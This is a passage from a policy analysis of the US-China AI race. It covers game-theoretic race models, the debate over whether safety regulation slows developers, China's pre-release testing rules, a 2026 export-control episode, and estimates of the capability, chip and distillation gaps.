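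The security dilemma complicates the premise that the rival will not slow down. A government may correctly see that its rival is speeding up but not realize that the rival is responding to the government's own race. It could also make the opposite mistake, taking an ambitious rival for a frightened one and offering reassurance that the rival exploits.

### How competition reduces safety

In the payoff tables, a state either regulates or does not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let competitors choose how much safety to give up. Their model works as follows:

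1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If μ is small, cutting corners does.
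4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity is thus the harm of losing divided by the harm of a disaster. In the illustration above, losing the lead did 30 units of harm and an accident did 100, so enmity would be 0.3.

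Each team cuts safety until another cut would lose as much as it gains. If there are n teams and none knows its own or any other team's capability, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain equals the loss at a safety level of s = μ/(en), which leaves a chance of disaster of 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

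Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
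| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and so does making skill more important than risk-taking. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a margin of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2. If the model is right, a warning that China is only months behind could itself make American developers less careful.

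The percentages show only the direction of each effect, since nobody can measure μ for a real industry. The model also leaves out much that matters for regulation. Its teams choose once and cannot respond when a rival cuts corners, and it includes no government that could set a minimum level of safety for them all. The race ends with the first AI, so a second team can neither catch up nor cause a disaster of its own. The model also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other. Abraham and colleagues add that it does not explain what makes a country invest in speed.

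### What changes when rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed continuously instead of choosing only once, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. The further it goes beyond that point, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint is not, and if it is high, restraint is stable but all-out racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, as in a stag hunt.

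The gain from racing can be small and still keep the race going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's middle-range examples, two firms would be better off if they both kept pace with safety research. But a leader whose rival will race regardless earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, a difference of about 1.5%. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments have more to lose than profits, which should make restraint easier if they take the danger seriously.

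They also reach a different conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made competitors less safe because teams used it to decide how far to cut their precautions. Those teams chose only once, so nobody could punish a rival for cutting corners. When competitors can adjust as they go, information also lets them punish cheating, so it can support restraint as well as undermine it. If a firm can hide a new model for some time before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. Verification is therefore important, even though knowing that a rival is close can still tempt a leader to cut corners.

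*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to build superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for the harm from a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe victory. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each should pause whatever the other does. When the states are not evenly matched, the one that is behind may have different incentives from the one that is ahead.

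One state may have a lead large enough to give it an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy. That state should pause, whatever the follower does, once the harm from catastrophe exceeds about 1.4 times the value of victory. But the follower will race against a paused leader until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. An American official who fears that China would exploit a pause could point to this result. The result depends on the follower thinking the danger is fairly small, and a smaller prize for winning would lower both thresholds.

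Roussel and colleagues believe that states increasingly recognise the harm that losing control would cause, citing surveys, open letters, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new safety institutes. But the government actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, before Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise found that adding cumulative risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. The models agree on that point, but none of them can show that a particular government sees the risks as large enough to justify cooperation.

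### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) grants most of what supporters of a race believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner enough power to dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets it, and that others are racing or likely to race. It argues that racing is still against a country's own interests.

They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual racing is worth 2 to each side, and they revise it in three steps. First, the value of mutual racing falls to 1 because haste raises several risks, including misuse, loss of control and nuclear war. This gives the prisoner's dilemma in the table above. Racing alone then falls from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination if rivals can steal the leader's models, copy them through distillation (training a new model on their outputs) or sabotage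 the data centres. Finally, mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation brings its own benefits, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

Much of the paper covers the risks of mutual racing, but a worse outcome for both sides does not by itself remove the temptation to race alone. The argument depends on the other two revisions to the payoffs, which rest on harder judgements about the value of a lead and the benefits of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made their case more directly by also subtracting the risk of an accident from the payoff for racing alone. They say that only the order of their numbers matters, but a supporter of racing would dispute that order.

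Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study, so slowing development would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Racing also gives companies a reason to move staff from safety to capabilities. These points answer a general call for speed well, but they do not show that any particular rule would give researchers more time.

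They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think this condition is unrealistic because one state's choices affect the other's. In July 2025 they denied that a race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the open release of many leading models. Someone who thinks China is certain to race can therefore accept most of their argument and still oppose a strict American rule.

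In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind the race to argue against it. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, they say, racing to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states whose first priority is survival face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

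Rendall and colleagues describe three kinds of danger: the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or help to create an AI that nobody controls. They give reasons why the race might not lead to war. Two nuclear powers would have strong reasons not to attack each other's data centres, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. But a false belief that a rival was about to gain that ability could still make a crisis more dangerous.

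Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American lead, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of it for safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a leader with a wider margin can take more precautions. But the margin improves safety only if the leader uses some of it for that purpose, which a government that rejects every strict rule to preserve its lead never does.

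Rendall and colleagues also dispute that China is racing to superintelligence, citing its public statements and behaviour. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. This evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, and it has little bearing on competition for markets or military strength. Their most practical suggestion is that a country share its methods for controlling AI, which can reduce the danger from its rival without slowing its own developers. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident either.

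### Three questions of fact

For a given estimate of the accident risk, whether a state should hold back depends on three facts: how much the rule would slow development, what the lead is worth, and whether the rival would hold back. If the second country soon catches up, even a modest shared risk makes restraint worthwhile. In a stag hunt, a state should regulate if its rival does and not otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does better without the rule whatever its rival does, unless a penalty or a reward changes the payoffs.

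## Can a country regulate AI strictly and still lead?

If a strict rule barely slows developers, a country can adopt it whatever its rival does. Many supporters of regulation think most proposed rules are like this, and some add that good rules would make the country stronger.

Countries often regulate alone. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) points out that nobody would put off the Clean Air Act until China passed one too, because Americans breathe the cleaner air whatever China does. Even limits on greenhouse gases, which benefit the whole world, bring some benefit to the country that adopts them. A rule that kept an American model from helping criminals attack American hospitals would likewise protect Americans even if China had no such rule. The analogy is weaker for military competition, because China might gain an advantage if a rule slowed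 American AI laboratories, whereas it gains little when an American power station fits a filter.

### Three assumptions behind the race argument

The most thorough attack on the race argument comes from Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a state should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts that states are competing and asks whether deregulation makes them more secure. He finds that the belief depends on three assumptions:

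1. **Durable lead.** Deregulation produces a burst of speed, and the burst produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. **Drag.** Safety rules slow developers enough to affect the race. (Abiri confusingly calls this the "low drag" assumption.)
3. **Net strategic benefit.** Being first adds more to a country's security than fast, lightly governed development takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index to argue that a lead in AI doesn't last. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private AI investment. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication of models and researchers who change employers. He argues that if a lead lasts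 only months, a country that gives up safety rules is accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

Delay can still do harm when a lead is short, because any given delay uses up a larger share of it. Abiri therefore has to show that a lead of a few months is worth little, which is a question about strategic benefit. Rapid diffusion is also a problem for his position, because if dangerous abilities spread within months wherever they originate, an American rule cannot protect Americans for long from a model built elsewhere.

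On strategic benefit, Abiri argues that deregulation removes the tools that would reduce the danger in each of three periods, which he takes from the 2023 Senate testimony of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In the first year or so, the main danger is cheap disinformation and hacking. The usual remedies for disinformation, which all depend on regulation, are labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms rank posts, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Within one to three years, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and governments would need to screen orders for synthetic DNA and evaluate models. After that, there may be artificial general intelligence that nobody can control or recall.

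This is persuasive about dangers at home, but less so as evidence that a country which regulates alone becomes safer than one which races. Abiri's historical examples include the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for research that combines DNA from different organisms. Both were collective agreements, so they are better evidence about joint restraint than about restraint by one country. He is also careless in places. He writes that the weights of Llama 3 (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked within days, but the news report he cites is about an earlier Meta model that leaked in 2023. Meta published Llama 3 for anyone to download.

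### Drag in other industries

Abiri overreaches most when he calls the trade-off between innovation and safety "illusory". Most of his evidence comes from outside AI. One example is the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which new firms test products under supervision. Firms in the sandbox won authorisation 40% faster than usual, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chooses which firms enter, and it may choose those that would have attracted investment anyway. A sandbox also makes existing rules easier to follow, so its success could equally be a sign that the ordinary process is slow.

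His figures on medicines have a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and later passed further reforms. A regulator with enough staff and fixed deadlines can clearly work faster, but a 9.9-month review would still be longer than the American lead, which Sacks estimated at six to nine months. Abiri also presents a survey as "early data from AI-specific regulation", although it asked institutional investors about digital assets. His IBM example does concern AI. The company cut the time it took to clear data for use by about 60%, but it did so with standards it had adopted voluntarily.

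Economists have measured how much regulation slows innovation more carefully outside AI. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French firms, which face many extra labour rules once they employ 50 people. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size. Firms just below the threshold also respond less to new demand for their products, apparently because growing would bring them under the extra rules. The economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5%. Most of the loss was in minor improvements, and radical inventions fell much less.

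AI laws with compute thresholds could have a similar effect. A developer might train a model just below 10²⁶ operations to avoid the duties that begin there. This would be self-defeating for a company trying to build the world's best model, so the effect would probably be strongest among smaller developers that might otherwise have caught up.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half. The missing launches may matter more than the closures, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed. But many app makers are tiny, and a legal duty that ends a two-person project may barely affect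 a company that spends billions on data centres.

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the economist Michael Porter, who proposed with Claas van der Linde in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push firms into innovations that partly or even fully offset the cost of complying. Later reviews partly support this. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec and colleagues, 2013) found it fairly well established that stricter rules lead to more innovation, but found mixed evidence that they make firms more competitive. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. Abiri cites an analysis of 58 studies as confirming that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but his footnote describes the result as higher productivity rather than more innovation.

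Environmental rules mostly encourage cleaner technology. By analogy, AI safety rules should encourage safer AI, which may or may not be more capable. Safety and capability overlap as goals, because better control of models would help a developer sell them to hospitals and armies. But a company that moves its best researchers from capability to safety is likely to slow down somewhat, at least for a time.

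Abiri accepts that bad rules hold an industry back. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' expenses by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. His more defensible conclusion is that how a rule is designed matters more than whether one exists.

### China's rules and its catch-up

China has required AI developers to submit to tests before release since 2023, and its companies have still become much more competitive. The government issued rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, written after ChatGPT appeared, go furthest. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes what a company must do before it offers a model to the public:

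1. It registers the model with the government.
2. It screens the training data for forbidden content.
3. It asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly".
4. It waits for regulators to approve the release.

The measures slowed companies at first. Some waited several months for an answer, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months, according to Abiri. He also writes that most leading Chinese models passed "within weeks", which seems to contradict the Baidu case, but both could be true if the process became faster once companies had standardised their paperwork. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, less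 than a month after the measures took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry*.

China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content, on psychological harm to users and on job losses. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, the political scientist Madeline Carr (2026) criticises American proposals for assuming that the West must build a system of rules first and that China will be the last, difficult member to join. She notes that China already has an extensive system of its own.

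In mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind American ones, and the gap seemed likely to grow. By early 2025, Chinese developers were producing models that could compete with American ones and ran more efficiently. The success of one of them, DeepSeek, cut the value of American technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars. Sheehan considers China's AI rules throughout this period the most burdensome in the world, and far more demanding than either version of President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing.

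Sheehan credits the catch-up mostly to China's supply of top researchers and the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba. He thinks access to capital, talent and compute matters far more than policy, and American companies have since used their advantage in capital and compute to regain some ground. But he also thinks China's style of regulation helped. Chinese officials, who call this style "small, fast, flexible", issue narrow rules one at a time and leave many details to technical standards that companies help to write.

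China's record refutes the strongest form of the race argument, that mandatory testing before release makes it impossible to compete. But nobody can know whether China would have caught up sooner without regulation. The rules may have slowed it moderately while other advantages more than made up for the delay.

The government also tried to limit how much its rules would slow AI development. Its measures apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train a stronger model and use it internally while its product waits for approval. Before adopting the measures, officials removed a requirement to license every service in advance and an accuracy standard that developers could not have met. Abiri sees this as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, in which China kept the rules that protect censorship and dropped some of those that would have slowed its companies most.

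The main objection to the Chinese example is that controls on content differ from limits on capability. A model that refuses to criticise the Communist Party can be as good at mathematics, programming or hacking as one that will criticise it. A developer can often teach a finished model to avoid certain subjects, whereas a limit on training or the growth of capabilities would restrict the model's general abilities. Some influential Chinese experts reject limits of that kind. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said in December 2026, "Development is paramount." Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

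China's experience is therefore most relevant to registration, data screening and tests before release, which the draft SAFE AI Act would also require. Even there the comparison is imperfect, because an American test would check for dangerous abilities such as designing a weapon. A developer whose model failed might have to weaken the model itself, which would probably reduce its usefulness more than refusing a few political questions would.

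Beijing has put its developers at a different kind of disadvantage. After Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Chinese officials discouraged the country's laboratories from buying them in order to create demand for domestic chips, even though the H200 outperforms the Chinese chips available. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a sign that China is not sprinting towards artificial general intelligence. China might also be trying to win a longer race by ending its dependence on American suppliers. Either way, the government was willing to give up some speed now for something it valued more.

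### What rules have cost in Europe and the United States

Opponents of regulation often point to Europe, which has strict rules and few frontier developers. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour regulation, treat Europe as a warning, though they also mention its shortage of venture capital. The EU's AI Act can hardly have caused Europe to fall behind, because American companies took the lead long before the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties date only from August 2026. The GDPR is older and a more plausible cause, but *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, by the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024), gives more weight to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

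Estimates of the AI Act's cost depend heavily on their assumptions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of technology, calculated in 2021 that the proposed Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It applied a 17% surcharge to AI spending in general. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that the 17% was meant only for high-risk systems, and only for companies that did not already follow similar procedures. Both sides were discussing a draft, and mostly its rules for uses such as hiring and credit, so their figures are weak evidence of how much the final Act slows a frontier laboratory.

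In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months. It explained that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready, and it presented the wider package as a way to cut costs and make European companies more competitive. A month earlier it had withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. Britain also delayed a planned AI bill in 2025, which Abiri attributes partly to ministers' fear that prescriptive rules would scare off investors. These retreats are evidence that governments worry regulation will slow AI development, but they do not establish how much it does. The missing standards are a real problem, though, because a company that does not know what the law will require may delay a product or do the same work twice.

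Counting bills can exaggerate the regulatory burden in the United States. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but only about 11% became law, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. Many concerned deepfakes and consumer protection, which have little to do with training a frontier model. California's SB 53 does apply to frontier developers, but it mainly requires transparency and protects whistleblowers.

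The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt. Spending figures support this for reporting laws. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If a law made those companies spend $250 million a year on publishing frameworks and reports, which is a generous estimate, compliance would equal less than 0.04% of that total. This comparison is less useful for licensing rules, which burden companies mainly by delaying them.

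The American government took a much stricter approach in June 2026, using export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. They were unavailable for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

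Competitors took advantage immediately. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and promoted it as free of national restrictions. A Japanese laboratory advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the American order. Developers can't train a frontier model in a day, so the order can have affected only the releases' timing and marketing. But a foreign hospital or bank that saw an American service disappear without warning would have good reason to look for a second supplier.

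The episode is stronger evidence against sudden orders than against regulation. The Commerce Department gave neither Anthropic nor its customers time to prepare, and a ban based on nationality was a clumsy way to fix a flaw in a model's safeguards. A law with published tests and deadlines might have fixed the flaw with much less disruption. Abiri similarly argues that clear rules set in advance can be faster in practice than unpredictable enforcement.

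The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* concluded that America had in effect begun to license AI releases and was unlikely to stop. If so, the country leading in AI already has something close to a strict rule. But the arrangement is only months old, so its effect on America's lead is hard to judge.

Regulation might also help in the race for adoption. *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, notes that the Chinese government can order people to use AI, whereas Americans have to be persuaded. Americans will not use systems they distrust, so weakening their protections could slow adoption. This argument probably applies better to hospitals, schools and banks than to ordinary consumers, since hundreds of millions of people already use AI services that face few safety rules.

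### Would American rules slow China too?

No country has yet enforced a strict limit on the capability of frontier models. China tests models' outputs, Europe mainly requires developers to assess and report risks, and the American order of June 2026 restricted access to models that Anthropic had already built. The evidence on how much regulation slows developers therefore cannot show how much a country would lose by capping training or the growth of capabilities. Such a cap would surely slow the country's developers, because that is its purpose, so the effect on its lead would depend on whether China slowed down as well.

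*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a summary by ChinaTechNews, presents an argument that the United States could regulate AI strictly and still lead. The argument appeared in September 2026, after Trump had again rejected tighter regulation. It compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it. Chinese developers make up for a shortage of compute partly by distilling American models, so if American development slows, Chinese development has to slow too. American rules could then reduce the danger from both countries' models. The analysis adds that unregulated American models are already helping hostile foreigners. Anthropic had just reported that users in China, Russia and Iran, among other countries, had used its Claude models for hacking, surveillance, fraud and weapons development.

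Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, lists other ways American advances reach China, including openly released models, hiring, academic collaboration and theft. But Chinese developers do not depend entirely on these routes. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, distillation can improve a model only so far, and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* attributes their progress to a mixture of distillation, new designs and engineering skill.

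A simple model shows why this matters. Measure progress in months of work at the current American pace, so that the United States advances by v = 1 each month. Suppose China would advance by r = 0.4 on its own, and that copying also closes a fraction k = 0.1 of the gap each month. The gap stops changing when both countries move at the same speed, which happens at

gap = (v − r) / k = (1 − 0.4) / 0.1 = 6 months.

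Suppose American rules reduce v to 0.8. China eventually slows to 0.8 as well, as the speedboat comparison predicts, but the gap shrinks from six months to four. If the rules reduced v below 0.4, China would overtake the United States and continue at its own pace. The numbers are invented, but for any follower that partly copies and partly innovates, slowing the leader both slows the follower and shrinks the lead.

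Rules that make copying harder would instead widen the gap. If American developers slowed to 0.8 but better security halved the rate of copying, the gap would grow to eight months. Combining limits on development with strict protection against theft and distillation could therefore slow both countries and leave the United States further ahead. It is unclear whether any government could halve the rate of copying, because many of Elgan's routes are legal.

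Some foreign policy hawks now think the United States can, under certain conditions, slow AI development and still lead. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, Hal Brands argues that if the country wants to pause or pace frontier development, it must also make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

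## How large is the lead, and what is it worth?

How much the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends partly on the size of the lead. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months, mostly because they measure different things.

### Measuring the gap

In April 2026, CAISI, the federal testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it about eight months behind the best American models. It used a method that psychologists developed for exams, item response theory, which works out each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model with capability θ (theta) solves a task of difficulty δ (delta) with probability

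p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

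In DeepSeek's own results, the same model matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, but both models scored at least 96%, which left little room for a gap. On an unpublished CAISI test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. Developers can choose which results to report, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate deserves more trust.

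Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this suggests a somewhat shorter lag than CAISI estimated.

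Even with perfect tests, the lead in months would depend on how it is calculated. Suppose the best American model scores 110 in April, a new one scores 120 in July, and a Chinese model reaches 113 in September. The gap is five months if measured from the April model, which the Chinese model has passed, and two months if measured from the July model, which it has not yet matched. A smooth line between the two American scores gives a gap of about four months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the smooth line because developers release models in jumps.

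Headlines often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These votes are used to calculate ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

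The 2.7% gap is the 39-point difference divided by 1,464, but the rating scale has no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction based on the ratings. The Next Web compared the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those were differences in test scores, not Arena ratings. The previous year's AI Index had reported an Arena gap of 1.7% in February 2025, so by this measure the lead had grown slightly.

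Other percentages have the same problem. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, also a record low. The figures for March, June and October may come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap doubled and then halved.

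In internal discussions in October 2026, DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at three to six months, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarises reporting by The Information. This is one of the most recent estimates. Together, the better measures suggest a lead of roughly four to eight months in released models. The lead inside the laboratories may be different, because companies on both sides may have stronger unreleased models.

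### Chips and money

America's lead in compute is much larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compared the leading chip designers of the two countries. They estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and that Huawei's best chip had about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two ratios puts Huawei's output of computing power at roughly 4% of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, mainly because export controls prevent China from buying the machines that print the densest chips.

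The 4% figure compares two companies rather than two countries. Huawei made only about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025, and American firms other than Nvidia also design AI chips. Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips they imported, smuggled or rented abroad, so they have had more compute than Chinese factories could supply.

American companies also plan to spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. America's four largest cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. But China has an advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American companies warn that power shortages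 are holding up their data centres.

Chinese developers are only months behind despite having much less compute. Chan argues that this is partly because scarcity has made them efficient. Many Chinese models activate only some of their parameters for each word they process, and developers compress models by storing their numbers less precisely. A follower can also waste less compute on ideas that fail, because it knows from the leader's success which results are achievable.

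### How a lead erodes

Published research lets rivals use an idea without having to discover it themselves. Chinese researchers are well placed to do this, and Chan notes that they made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. But American companies now publish less of their most advanced work. Open-weight releases share whole models, and these now often come from China. When DeepSeek published a way for a model to process long texts with less computation, its Chinese competitor Z.ai adopted it. Open releases therefore help Chinese developers keep up with one another as well as with the United States.

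A follower can get some of the benefit of a stronger model's training through distillation, which requires only the model's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described campaigns that spread questions over many accounts to avoid detection.

Starting in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation much harder. Parekh reports that, according to Chinese researchers, the companies' newest models put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a source who says Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards. Z.ai released a smaller model,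 GLM-5.4, that month instead. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

Stealing a model's weights would save a follower even more. GLM-5.5 is planned to have 3 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive. A thief would have the full model at once and could remove its safeguards. But the thief would not get the team that built the model or the chips to serve millions of users, and so could fall behind again when the next generation appeared.

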